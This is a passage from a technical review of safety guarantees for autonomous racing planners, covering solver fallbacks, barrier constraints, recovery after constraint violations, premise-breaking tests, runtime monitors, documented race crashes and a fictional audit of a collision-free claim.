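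Jerez and colleagues then switch to the alternating direction method of multipliers (ADMM), which loses part of this certification. ADMM keeps two copies of the plan, one that satisfies the vehicle model and one that satisfies the limits, and each iteration is meant to bring them closer together. If the iterations stop too soon, neither copy is guaranteed to satisfy both sets of conditions. Hartmann and Naghizadeh's planner allows ADMM 25 iterations in each of five rounds of linear approximation.

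A plan can also arrive late. HILEPP-I took 6.9 ms on average and at most 9.56 ms to compute a plan, and a car at 60 m/s travels 57 cm in 9.56 ms. A planner can compensate by predicting where the car will be when the calculation ends and planning from there. This requires a deadline that the solver always meets, but the solver may take longer than the maximum time measured in experiments.

### Falling back on the last valid plan

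If the solver fails, the car can continue along its previous plan, as Wabersich and Zeilinger's predictive filter does. But with soft constraints the problem nearly always has a solution, so the solver rarely reports a failure, and the program may replace a safe old plan with a new one that leads to a collision. The program therefore needs to check separately whether a plan is valid.

1. Before the deadline, the program runs the new plan's controls through the full vehicle model and checks every original constraint, without slack.
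2. If the plan passes, the program stores it and the car follows it.
3. If the plan fails or comes late, the car carries out the next step of the stored plan.
4. If the stored plan runs out, a terminal controller takes over.

With this test, safety still depends on the vehicle model, the predictions and a control invariant terminal set, but no longer on whether the solver converged. Checking one trajectory takes far less computation than searching for one, so the program can reserve time for the check at the end of each cycle.

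A stored plan becomes less reliable with age. If it assumes that a 600 kg leader will hold its speed and the leader brakes fully instead, the prediction is wrong by 4 m after half a second. The stored plan should therefore be a fail-safe trajectory that allows for such braking, and the program should discard the plan's guarantee as soon as an opponent leaves its prediction set. Model error also accumulates, so the stored plan needs tightened constraints and a feedback law.

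Reiter and colleagues do not describe a fallback for HILEPP. Their program passes on whatever the solver returns, and even a valid stored plan would end in a terminal set that is not control invariant.

### Collisions between two time steps

A plan may meet every constraint at each time step and still pass through an obstacle between steps. At a closing speed of 30 m/s, the distance between a car and an obstacle changes by 3 m in HILEPP's 0.1 s step, so a forbidden circle of 1.4 m radius around debris on the track can fit between two consecutive positions of the car.

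Cars are longer, so a plan can only cut across the side of their forbidden region. The following table gives the greatest sideways intrusion that no check would detect, assuming an ellipse with semi-axes of 5.04 m and 3.56 m and a straight pass alongside it.

| Closing speed | Distance between checks | Undetected intrusion |
|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s | 1 m | 2 cm |
| 30 m/s | 3 m | 16 cm |
| 60 m/s | 6 m | 70 cm |

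The empty space inside the covering shapes would absorb these intrusions for HILEPP's cars, which touch side by side only at 1.90 m. A planner with tighter shapes would have less margin. Track edges are less of a problem because, under HILEPP's cap on sideways acceleration, the car can stray only about 2 cm over an edge between two valid positions.

Halving the time step reduces the intrusion at 30 m/s from 16 cm to 4 cm, but doubles the number of steps in a 5 s plan. Widening the ellipse, by about 17 cm at 30 m/s, or checking extra points between the steps after the solver finishes usually takes less computation. The fallback test can include those extra points.

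### A policy that tunes a barrier constraint

Several of these problems occur together in a recent racing planner. Jardali, Yin and Liu (2026), in *Safe Overtaking for Autonomous Racing Using Hierarchical Optimization and Learning-Based Control*, trained a policy to adjust how quickly the car may approach its opponents. Their planner measures safety with a function $h$ that is positive outside an ellipse around the opponent, zero on its edge and negative inside. The barrier condition is

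$$h(x_{k+1})\ge(1-\gamma)\,h(x_k),\qquad 0<\gamma\le1,$$

where $\gamma$ is the decay parameter, the largest share of $h$ that the car may lose in one step. As an illustration, let $h$ be the spare gap to the car ahead in metres and the time step 0.1 s. With a spare gap of 20 m, $\gamma=0.05$ permits the gap to shrink by 1 m per step, a closing speed of 10 m/s. With 4 m left, it permits only 2 m/s. With $\gamma=1$, the condition only requires that $h$ not become negative, like an ordinary collision constraint.

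If the condition holds at every step, a car that starts with $h\ge0$ keeps $h\ge0$, even if $\gamma$ changes each time, so the policy can only make the ordinary constraint stricter. But the argument works only if every safe state has a control that satisfies the condition, and a car with limited brakes may not have one. Jardali and colleagues don't prove that their car always does. They make all the nonlinear constraints soft, including the barrier condition, so that the solver can return a plan even when it can't satisfy them.

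The planner has two levels. The upper level decides whether to pass each opponent on the left or the right, and keeps the chosen side for the whole planning horizon. It makes this decision by solving a mixed-integer quadratic program, an optimisation problem in which some variables can only be 0 or 1. The lower level is an MPC controller that follows the resulting path subject to the barrier condition. Both levels predict that opponents will move at constant speed.

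Jardali and colleagues trained the policy in simulation on the Laguna Seca circuit, with a reward for overtaking and a penalty for collisions and leaving the track. They then compared it with six fixed values of $\gamma$ on four circuits, with 25 episodes per circuit and setting. An episode counts as a success if the car lasts 200 s without a collision or track violation.

| Decay parameter | Indianapolis | Kentucky | Laguna Seca | Monza | Total of 100 |
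|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set by the policy | 18 | 12 | 19 | 18 | 67 |
| 0.05 | 7 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 0.15 | 11 | 10 | 17 | 15 | 53 |
| 0.30 | 14 | 11 | 16 | 17 | 58 |
| 0.50 | 11 | 14 | 12 | 21 | 58 |
| 0.70 | 17 | 6 | 14 | 20 | 57 |
| 0.95 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 0 | 11 |

The policy's lead over the best fixed settings, 67 successes against 58, is not statistically significant. A two-proportion test gives a p-value of about 0.19, so if the policy and the fixed settings were equally good, a difference at least this large would arise by chance about one time in five. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 4 percentage points worse for the policy to 22 points better. Seven of the policy's nine extra successes over $\gamma=0.50$ come from Laguna Seca, where it trained. On the other three circuits, the policy succeeds in 48 of 75 runs and $\gamma=0.50$ in 46.

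Extreme settings are clearly bad, though. The strictest barrier, $\gamma=0.05$, led to 90 failures, even though in theory it should be the safest. Jardali and colleagues don't isolate the cause. One likely explanation is that a very strict barrier often conflicts with the track edges or control limits, forcing the solver to use slack.

Removing the passing-side planner had a larger effect. In a separate test at Laguna Seca, the success rate fell from 60% to 10% with $\gamma$ fixed at 0.50 and from 50% to 20% with the learned policy. Jardali and colleagues attribute this to poor local solutions, because the MPC controller had to choose a side, got stuck, and alternated between left and right. The reported rates and driving times imply only ten episodes per configuration. Across the fixed setting and the policy, 11 of 20 episodes succeeded with the planner and 3 of 20 without it, which is unlikely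 to be chance (p ≈ 0.02). The fixed setting and the policy each succeeded in 7 of 20 episodes across the runs with and without the planner, so this test doesn't show a difference between them either.

Jardali and colleagues state that their safety guarantee relies on the slack variables being inactive. Even with the policy, a third of the main episodes ended in a collision or off the track. A wrong vehicle model is an unlikely cause, because the simulator and the controller both use kinematic single-track models. The main remaining candidates are active slack, wrong predictions of opponents and poor solutions from the solver, but the paper doesn't report how many of these failures each one caused.

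The controller is fast enough for a real car. An MPC solution takes 1.6 ms on average, the choice of side takes 5.5 ms and the policy takes 0.8 ms. The team ran the planner on a small physical car, with a fixed $\gamma$ and a virtual opponent. That run shows the software works with real sensors and onboard computing, but it didn't test the learned policy or an encounter between physical cars.

### Recovering after a violation

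Ordinary slack variables may not bring a car back within a constraint it has broken. Suppose the best plan leaves the track by 30 cm ten steps from now. One step later, the rest of that plan still contains the same 30 cm violation, now nine steps away. The total slack hasn't changed, so the usual proof doesn't guarantee that it will shrink towards zero.

The recovery mechanism by Wabersich and Zeilinger solves this with a predictive control barrier function, which measures how far the car is from having a safe plan. At each step, their method first computes the smallest possible violation,

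$$h_{PB}(x)=\min\ \alpha_f\,\xi_N+\sum_{i=0}^{N-1}\|\xi_i\|,$$

subject to the vehicle model, hard limits on the controls, and

$$c(x_i)\le-\Delta_i+\xi_i,\qquad h_f(x_N)\le\xi_N,\qquad 0=\Delta_0<\Delta_1<\dots<\Delta_{N-1}.$$

Here $c(x)\le0$ are the original state constraints and $\xi_i\ge0$ are slack variables. The margins $\Delta_i$ make the constraints stricter further into the future. The terminal function $h_f$, with weight $\alpha_f$, is zero or negative in a safe terminal set, which is the opposite sign convention from Jardali and colleagues. A second optimisation then keeps the slacks fixed and finds the control closest to the learned policy's proposal.

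The margins grow with each predicted step, so the slack a plan needs shrinks as the car follows it. If the margins increase by 2 cm per step, a plan that leaves the track by 30 cm in ten steps has a margin of 20 cm and a slack of 50 cm at that point. One step later, the same point is nine steps away, so its margin is 18 cm and its slack is 48 cm. If the plan doesn't reach the terminal set, a terminal controller reduces $h_f$ instead. In both cases, a plan with less total violation exists at the next step.

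Wabersich and Zeilinger prove that $h_{PB}$ therefore falls towards zero and the system returns to the states that have a valid plan. The proof needs the following assumptions:

- The vehicle model is continuous, and the car follows it exactly after the initial disturbance.
- The permitted controls and the softened state constraints form closed, bounded sets.
- The designer has found a terminal function $h_f$ that some permitted control can always reduce outside the safe terminal set, at least within a known surrounding region.
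- The terminal weight $\alpha_f$ is large enough, and the car starts where $h_{PB}$ is below a known limit.

This method needs a barrier function only for the last state, so the function is easier to design than one for Jardali's planner, which applies its barrier condition at every planned step. Wabersich and Zeilinger construct the function from a linear approximation of the system, then check it on the nonlinear model by searching numerically for the worst case. For a nonlinear car model, this search may give strong evidence rather than proof, like the search by Tearle and colleagues.

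The simulation used a kinematic model of a car that had to stay within 2 m of a centre line at around 5 m/s. The planner looked 50 steps of 0.05 s ahead, and its margins grew by 0.004 per step, to about 20 cm of lateral position at the end. The simulated cars started from the extreme points of the region covered by the theorem, and all of them returned to the safe set. These runs contained no opponents and no further disturbances.

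The method ensures eventual recovery, but it sets no deadline and can't undo a collision. It also adds a second optimisation problem to each step, although the computer can solve it while the learned policy chooses its action. Because $h_{PB}$ is continuous, Wabersich and Zeilinger suggest approximating it with a neural network to save time. *Approximate predictive control barrier function for discrete-time systems* (2024) develops an approximate version. The designer must then include the approximation error among the premises.

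In racing, the greater obstacle is the proof's assumption that the constraints are fixed. It requires $c$ to stay the same from step to step, as it does for track edges. If an opponent moves into the gap that the recovery plan was using, the violation can grow again. The theorem therefore covers a car that has slid wide on an empty track, but not one that has come too close to an opponent.

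## Testing the guarantee and monitoring its assumptions

A safety guarantee for a racing planner can fail because the proof or the program contains an error, or because a premise of the proof is false on the track. A tester looks for errors by keeping every premise true and trying to make the car crash. The tester can then make a premise false on purpose to find out how much safety depends on it.

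Suppose a team claims that its car will never hit a leader that brakes at up to 25 m/s². If the car hits a leader that brakes at 24 m/s², the claim is wrong. If it hits one that brakes at 33 m/s², the claim may still be correct but is of little use in a race where cars brake that hard.

### Breaking one premise at a time

1. For each premise, write down the bound that the claim assumes.
2. Change one quantity in the simulated car or its surroundings, and leave the planner's own settings alone.
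3. Calculate what the change should do before running the test.
4. Increase the change until the car breaks a limit, and compare that value with the assumed bound.
5. Repeat the test with the relevant constraint switched off. If the car still doesn't crash, the scenario was too easy to test the constraint.

The calculation in the third step catches a common mistake. If the simulator and the planner read the car's mass from the same file, changing the file changes both, and the planner's predictions stay correct. The table lists some suitable changes for HILEPP and their expected effects.

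| Premise | Change | Expected effect |
|---|---|---|
| Model (grip) | Limit braking to 9.8 m/s² | Stopping distance from 60 m/s grows from 104 m to 184 m |
| Model (mass) | Add 100 kg | The same distance grows to 113 m |
| Tracking | Delay the brakes by 0.1 s | The same distance grows by 6 m |
| Estimate | Turn the estimated heading by one degree | At 60 m/s, the predicted position is 1 m off after one second |
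| Opponents | Let a 600 kg leader brake fully from 50 m/s | The ego vehicle needs a gap of 40 m |
| Later steps | Start on the outer edge of the tightest bend at 15 m/s | The car ends up 24 cm over the edge |
| Valid solution | Stop the solver after 5 ms | Many plans are unfinished, since HILEPP-I needs 6.9 ms on average |

The friction tests should include cold tyres. *TUM autonomous motorsport* (Betz and colleagues, 2022) describes the Technical University of Munich's entry in the Indy Autonomous Challenge, a series for full-size driverless race cars. At Indianapolis, the cores of the tyres reached at most 50 °C, well below their best range of 80–100 °C. The team's simulator used tyre data recorded in warm conditions, so its estimate of the car's limits had an unknown error. Instead of relying on that estimate, the team raised the speed on the track in small steps. Another team's car spun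 in testing on tyres at about 29 °C. *Fast and Modular Autonomy Software for Autonomous Racing Vehicles* (Saba, Adetunji and colleagues, 2024) concludes that tyre parameters from a data sheet are not enough.

Solver time has to be tested on the car's own computer with all the other programs running. During a qualifying run, Saba and colleagues discovered a fault that appeared only under full load. The computer dropped so many laser-scanner messages that the object detector received fewer than 5 scans a second instead of 20. Betz and colleagues list an average planning time of 104 ms and a maximum of 237 ms, in which a car at 60 m/s travels 14 m. Their test system switches off one software module at a random moment, and the rest of the software has to bring the car to a safe stop.

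Some failures occur only when more than one assumption is false. Betz and colleagues attribute their car's spin in the Las Vegas final of January 2022 to four causes, including a late sensor reading that created a false obstacle and acceleration limits that ignored the banking of the track. They had known about all four weaknesses and accepted them as trade-offs. After changing one assumption at a time, a tester should therefore change pairs, starting with those likely to occur together, such as cold tyres and a leading car that brakes early.

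### Opponents that brake, swerve or cause crashes

The simplest test opponents follow a script. One brakes fully in front of the ego vehicle, another swerves into its path during an overtake, and a third speeds up when the planner predicts it will yield. The tester should vary when each one acts, because a swerve may be harmless half a second earlier or later.

The test script should also include a breakdown. In the Abu Dhabi Autonomous Racing League's race at Imola in September 2026, a technical failure stopped the leading car abruptly, and the car less than a second behind ran into it (WAM, *UAE's Kinetiz wins A2RL's first international autonomous car race in Italy*, 2026). A planner that allows only for deliberate braking may underestimate how quickly a car can slow when it breaks down.

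A tester can use RL to train an opponent that is rewarded for collisions, to find dangerous moves that nobody thought of. The opponent must stay within the limits that the claim assumes, or it will learn to ram the ego vehicle from behind, which proves nothing about the planner. Within those limits, any collision that the claim excludes reveals an error in the proof or the program. Finding no collision is weaker evidence, because a better training method might have found one. The tester can then relax the limits one at a time to see which assumption matters most.

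### What shared code hides

If the simulator uses the planner's own vehicle model $F$, the one-step residual is always zero, however wrong $F$ is. A model that assumes twice the car's real braking passes this test just as a perfect one does, no matter how many runs are made. HILEPP's simulator and the one Jardali and colleagues used both have this weakness.

The simulator therefore needs a different and preferably more detailed model. *Head-to-Head autonomous racing at the limits of handling in the A2RL challenge* (Hoffmann, Sagmeister et al., 2026) describes how the Munich team later planned with a point-mass model and tested in a detailed simulator that included brake and tyre temperatures. Such a simulator can also be wrong, so the tester should run the commands from recorded drives through it and check that the simulated car does what the real one did.

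Opponents that run the planner's own code cause a similar problem. They brake where the ego vehicle would brake and give way when its planner predicts they will, so prediction errors in these tests can be much smaller than in a race. Hoffmann and colleagues write that their simulations risked overfitting for this reason. Changing the opponents' parameters did not remove the behavior they shared with the ego vehicle, and the researchers suggest a simulator in which different teams can race their software against each other.

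An opponent can also prevent a crash that the ego vehicle would have caused. In *Accelerating Real-World Overtaking in F1TENTH Racing Employing Reinforcement Learning Methods*, Steiner, van der Spuy and colleagues (2025) tested three driving programs on physical 1:10-scale cars. All three overtook more successfully against opponents trained by RL than against a simple program that steers towards the widest gap. The researchers observed that the trained opponents helped avoid collisions while being overtaken. To detect this, a tester can rerun each close encounter with an opponent that holds its course. If the cars then collide, the first run avoided a collision only because the opponent moved away.

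### What clean runs prove

Suppose each episode ends in a crash with probability $p$, independently of the others. The probability of $n$ clean episodes is $(1-p)^n$. The largest $p$ that is still compatible with them at 95% confidence solves

$$(1-p)^n=0.05,\qquad\text{so}\qquad p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

After 100 clean episodes, the true failure rate may still be about 3%. Reiter and colleagues tested HILEPP's trained policies over 100 one-minute episodes, so even a perfect record would be compatible with a crash every 34 minutes. To show that fewer than 1 in 10,000 episodes fail, a team needs about 30,000 clean one-minute episodes, or 500 hours of driving. If one episode ends in a crash, the team needs about 47,000 episodes in total.

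This calculation is valid only if the episodes are independent. If a team runs ten episodes on each of ten tracks, and the track alone decides whether the car crashes, the 100 episodes contain only ten independent results. The failure rate on a new track could then be as high as 26%.

The count also has to start again whenever the team changes the software. Otherwise a team could keep changing the planner until one version has a clean record by luck. A planner that crashes in 3% of episodes has about a 5% chance of completing 100 episodes without a crash. If a team tries 20 such versions, there is a 62% chance that at least one has a clean record.

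The episodes must come from the same conditions as the races the claim covers. If a leader brakes fully in one race out of 500, and the planner crashes every time this happens, 100 ordinary races will miss the problem 82% of the time, but a single stress test will reveal it. The overall failure rate is

$$p=\sum_c P(c)\,p_c,$$

where $P(c)$ is the probability of condition $c$ and $p_c$ the failure rate under it. If 100 stress tests with a braking leader are all clean, $p_c$ is below about 3%, and this condition adds at most 1 crash in 17,000 races. The team gets this bound from far fewer runs than it would need in ordinary races, but it has to know how often leaders brake fully, and conditions missing from its list don't appear in the sum.

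### Monitors that run while the car is driving

Some of the guarantee's assumptions can become false during a race, so the car needs to keep checking them. The table is based on HILEPP's time step of 0.1 s and horizon of 5 s.

| Monitor | Alarm | Earliest time of the alarm | What the car can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-step residual | The model error exceeds the assumed bound | 0.1 s after the error begins | Slow down and plan with a larger margin, if there is room |
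| Opponent's position | The opponent is outside its prediction set | The next measurement, plus the sensor delay | Follow the fail-safe trajectory, if it allowed for this move |
| Slack | A planned state exceeds a limit | Up to 5 s before the violation | Follow the last valid plan |
| Solver status | No finished plan at the deadline | Within the same planning cycle | Follow the last valid plan |

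The residual alarm sometimes comes early enough for the car to react. In the earlier example of lateral error, a steady error of twice the assumed size pushes the car out of its 0.5 m margin after four steps, but the alarm comes after one. That leaves 0.3 s, enough for HILEPP's full braking to slow the car by about 5 m/s.

Monitoring the residual may detect a loss of braking grip too late. If the tyres allow only 9.8 m/s² of braking instead of the predicted 17.2 m/s², the car's speed differs from the prediction by 0.7 m/s after a tenth of a second, which is easy to detect. But a car that started braking 104 m before an obstacle at 60 m/s can no longer stop in time, and on a straight the missing grip doesn't affect the residual until the car brakes. A short, hard braking test on an empty straight early in the session would give the planner a better limit, at least for that surface and tyre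 temperature.

The monitor needs to store old predictions of opponents' motion. If a 600 kg leader brakes fully while the planner predicts constant speed, the predicted position is wrong by 17 cm after 0.1 s and 67 cm after 0.2 s. With a tolerance of 50 cm for sensor noise, a monitor that checks only the latest prediction will never raise an alarm, because each new plan starts from the leader's new position and speed. Comparing speeds reveals the error sooner, since the leader has already lost 3.3 m/s after 0.1 s. But if the ego vehicle is following 20 m behind at 50 m/s with no room to pass, it can't avoid the collision even if it reacts at once, and the alarm only reduces the speed of the impact.

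A planner with a statistical set for racing and a rule-based set for safety should monitor both. An opponent that leaves the statistical set has done something rare, but the fail-safe trajectory still works. If it leaves the rule-based set, no guarantee remains, and the car can only try to reduce the harm.

Slack gives the earliest warning, but only of dangers the planner predicts. Each constraint needs its own slack threshold. HILEPP's quadratic penalty on excess speed produces some slack whenever the policy's target speed exceeds the top speed, so an alarm triggered by any nonzero slack would go off constantly. Solver status is the quickest to check, but it doesn't replace the independent check of each plan.

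Frequent false alarms make a monitor useless. If the residual exceeds its threshold in 1% of steps during normal driving, the alarm will sound six times a minute. Requiring three such steps in a row reduces this to about once in 28 hours if the errors are independent, and delays the alarm by 0.2 s. Real errors tend to cluster, so the team has to measure the rate on recorded drives.

### Two crashes with a documented cause

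In April 2024, at the first event of the Abu Dhabi league on the Yas Marina circuit, the Munich team's car ran into its opponent during a two-car duel. Its software had predicted that the opponent would aim for the apex, the innermost point of the corner, and planned to follow that car through the next two turns, but the opponent braked earlier than predicted.

The assumption that failed here was the prediction of opponents. Hoffmann and colleagues explain that the planner received one predicted trajectory per opponent, based on a precomputed racing line, and conclude that a single trajectory can't capture how much opponents' behaviour varies. The planner chose among sampled trajectories instead of solving an MPC problem, and it treated collision risk as a penalty. The crash therefore doesn't contradict any theorem about MPC, but an MPC planner with the same prediction could have accepted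 the same plan. The team then simulated many overtaking scenarios with different settings and won the four-car final.

The other crash, in a semifinal against the Munich team at Las Vegas in January 2022, began when the radar on TII EuroRacing's car falsely detected a stationary obstacle. According to *er.autopilot 1.0* (2023), the team's account, the planner responded with a series of abrupt manoeuvres, and the car's heading differed from the planned one by more than 6 degrees. A safety check then applied the brakes hard at over 200 km/h. The car spun and hit the track boundary, although the MPC controller was still applying corrective steering.

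The team blames the threshold, which it had set without considering such extreme situations. In simulation, the controller had handled similar conditions correctly with the check switched off. The tyres were also below their normal temperature. The team writes that the effect of hard braking at that speed should have been easy to foresee, and it proposes limiting the hard brake mostly to low speeds and to cases where the car doesn't carry out its commands.

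An emergency response therefore needs its own list of assumptions. Full braking in a straight line relies on the car pointing along the track, its tyres having grip to spare and nobody being close behind. Hoffmann and colleagues describe three responses that depend on what still works. If the planner is running, the car slows to a stop while it continues to plan. If not, it follows the last safe emergency trajectory. It applies all the brakes with the wheels straight only when it can no longer drive itself safely. Testers should trigger each response in bends, in traffic and on cold tyres, including when nothing is wrong.

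### Auditing a fictional claim

In this invented example, a team announces that its planner "guarantees collision-free racing at up to 60 m/s" and cites 500 simulated races without a collision. The planner assumes that the ego vehicle brakes at 12 m/s² or more and reacts within 0.1 s, and that any car it follows brakes at no more than 15 m/s². Each plan covers 5 s and ends with the ego vehicle at a standstill.

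The auditor first checks the arithmetic. At 60 m/s, the ego vehicle covers 6 m before it reacts and needs another 150 m to stop, while the leader needs 120 m. The safe gap is therefore 36 m, which is what the planner uses. Braking at 12 m/s² from 60 m/s takes exactly 5 s, so the horizon is just long enough. The proof is correct for a leader on a straight, but it doesn't cover cars alongside or behind.

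The auditor then tests the premises.

| Premise | The team's evidence | What the auditor finds |
|---|---|---|
| Model | No collisions in simulation | The simulator uses the planner's vehicle model. On the track, the car brakes at 12 m/s² on warm tyres but 9 m/s² on cold ones |
| Opponents | No collisions in simulation | All opponents run the team's own code. The rules of the race set no limit on braking, and one rival's car reaches 20 m/s² |
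| Valid solution | The solver always returned a plan | The obstacle slack was above zero in 7 of the 500 races, and the program has no stored plan to fall back on |
| Monitoring | A residual alarm that triggers full braking | The team has never tested the response in a bend |
| Clean runs | 500 races | The races used only 50 different starts, and repeated starts gave almost identical races |

On cold tyres, the ego vehicle needs 200 m to stop, and the safe gap grows from 36 m to 86 m. If the gap is only 36 m and the leader brakes at 15 m/s², the cars collide with a speed difference of about 21 m/s. On warm tyres, if the leader brakes at 20 m/s², the safe gap is 66 m, and with a gap of 36 m the cars collide with a speed difference of about 24 m/s. The planner would accept the 36 m gap as safe in both cases.

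The 500 races count as about 50 independent ones, so the collision rate in the team's own simulator could be as high as almost 6%. In the seven races with slack, the guarantee didn't apply, and the cars may have avoided contact only because of the empty space in the covering shapes or because the opponent moved away.

The team can fix some of these problems. It can check every plan independently and store the last valid one. Until the tyres are warm, it can keep the car below 45 m/s and use the measured 9 m/s². It can also ask the organiser for a limit on braking, or assume 20 m/s² and follow at a greater distance. The changed program needs new test runs, and 300 independent races without a collision would show a collision rate below 1% under the simulated conditions.

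If the team makes these changes and assumes that the leader brakes at up to 20 m/s², it can defend the narrower claim that, on a straight, the car will not run into a leader that brakes at 20 m/s² or less. The claim assumes that the car starts with a valid plan, reacts within 0.1 s and has warm tyres that allow at least 12 m/s² of braking.
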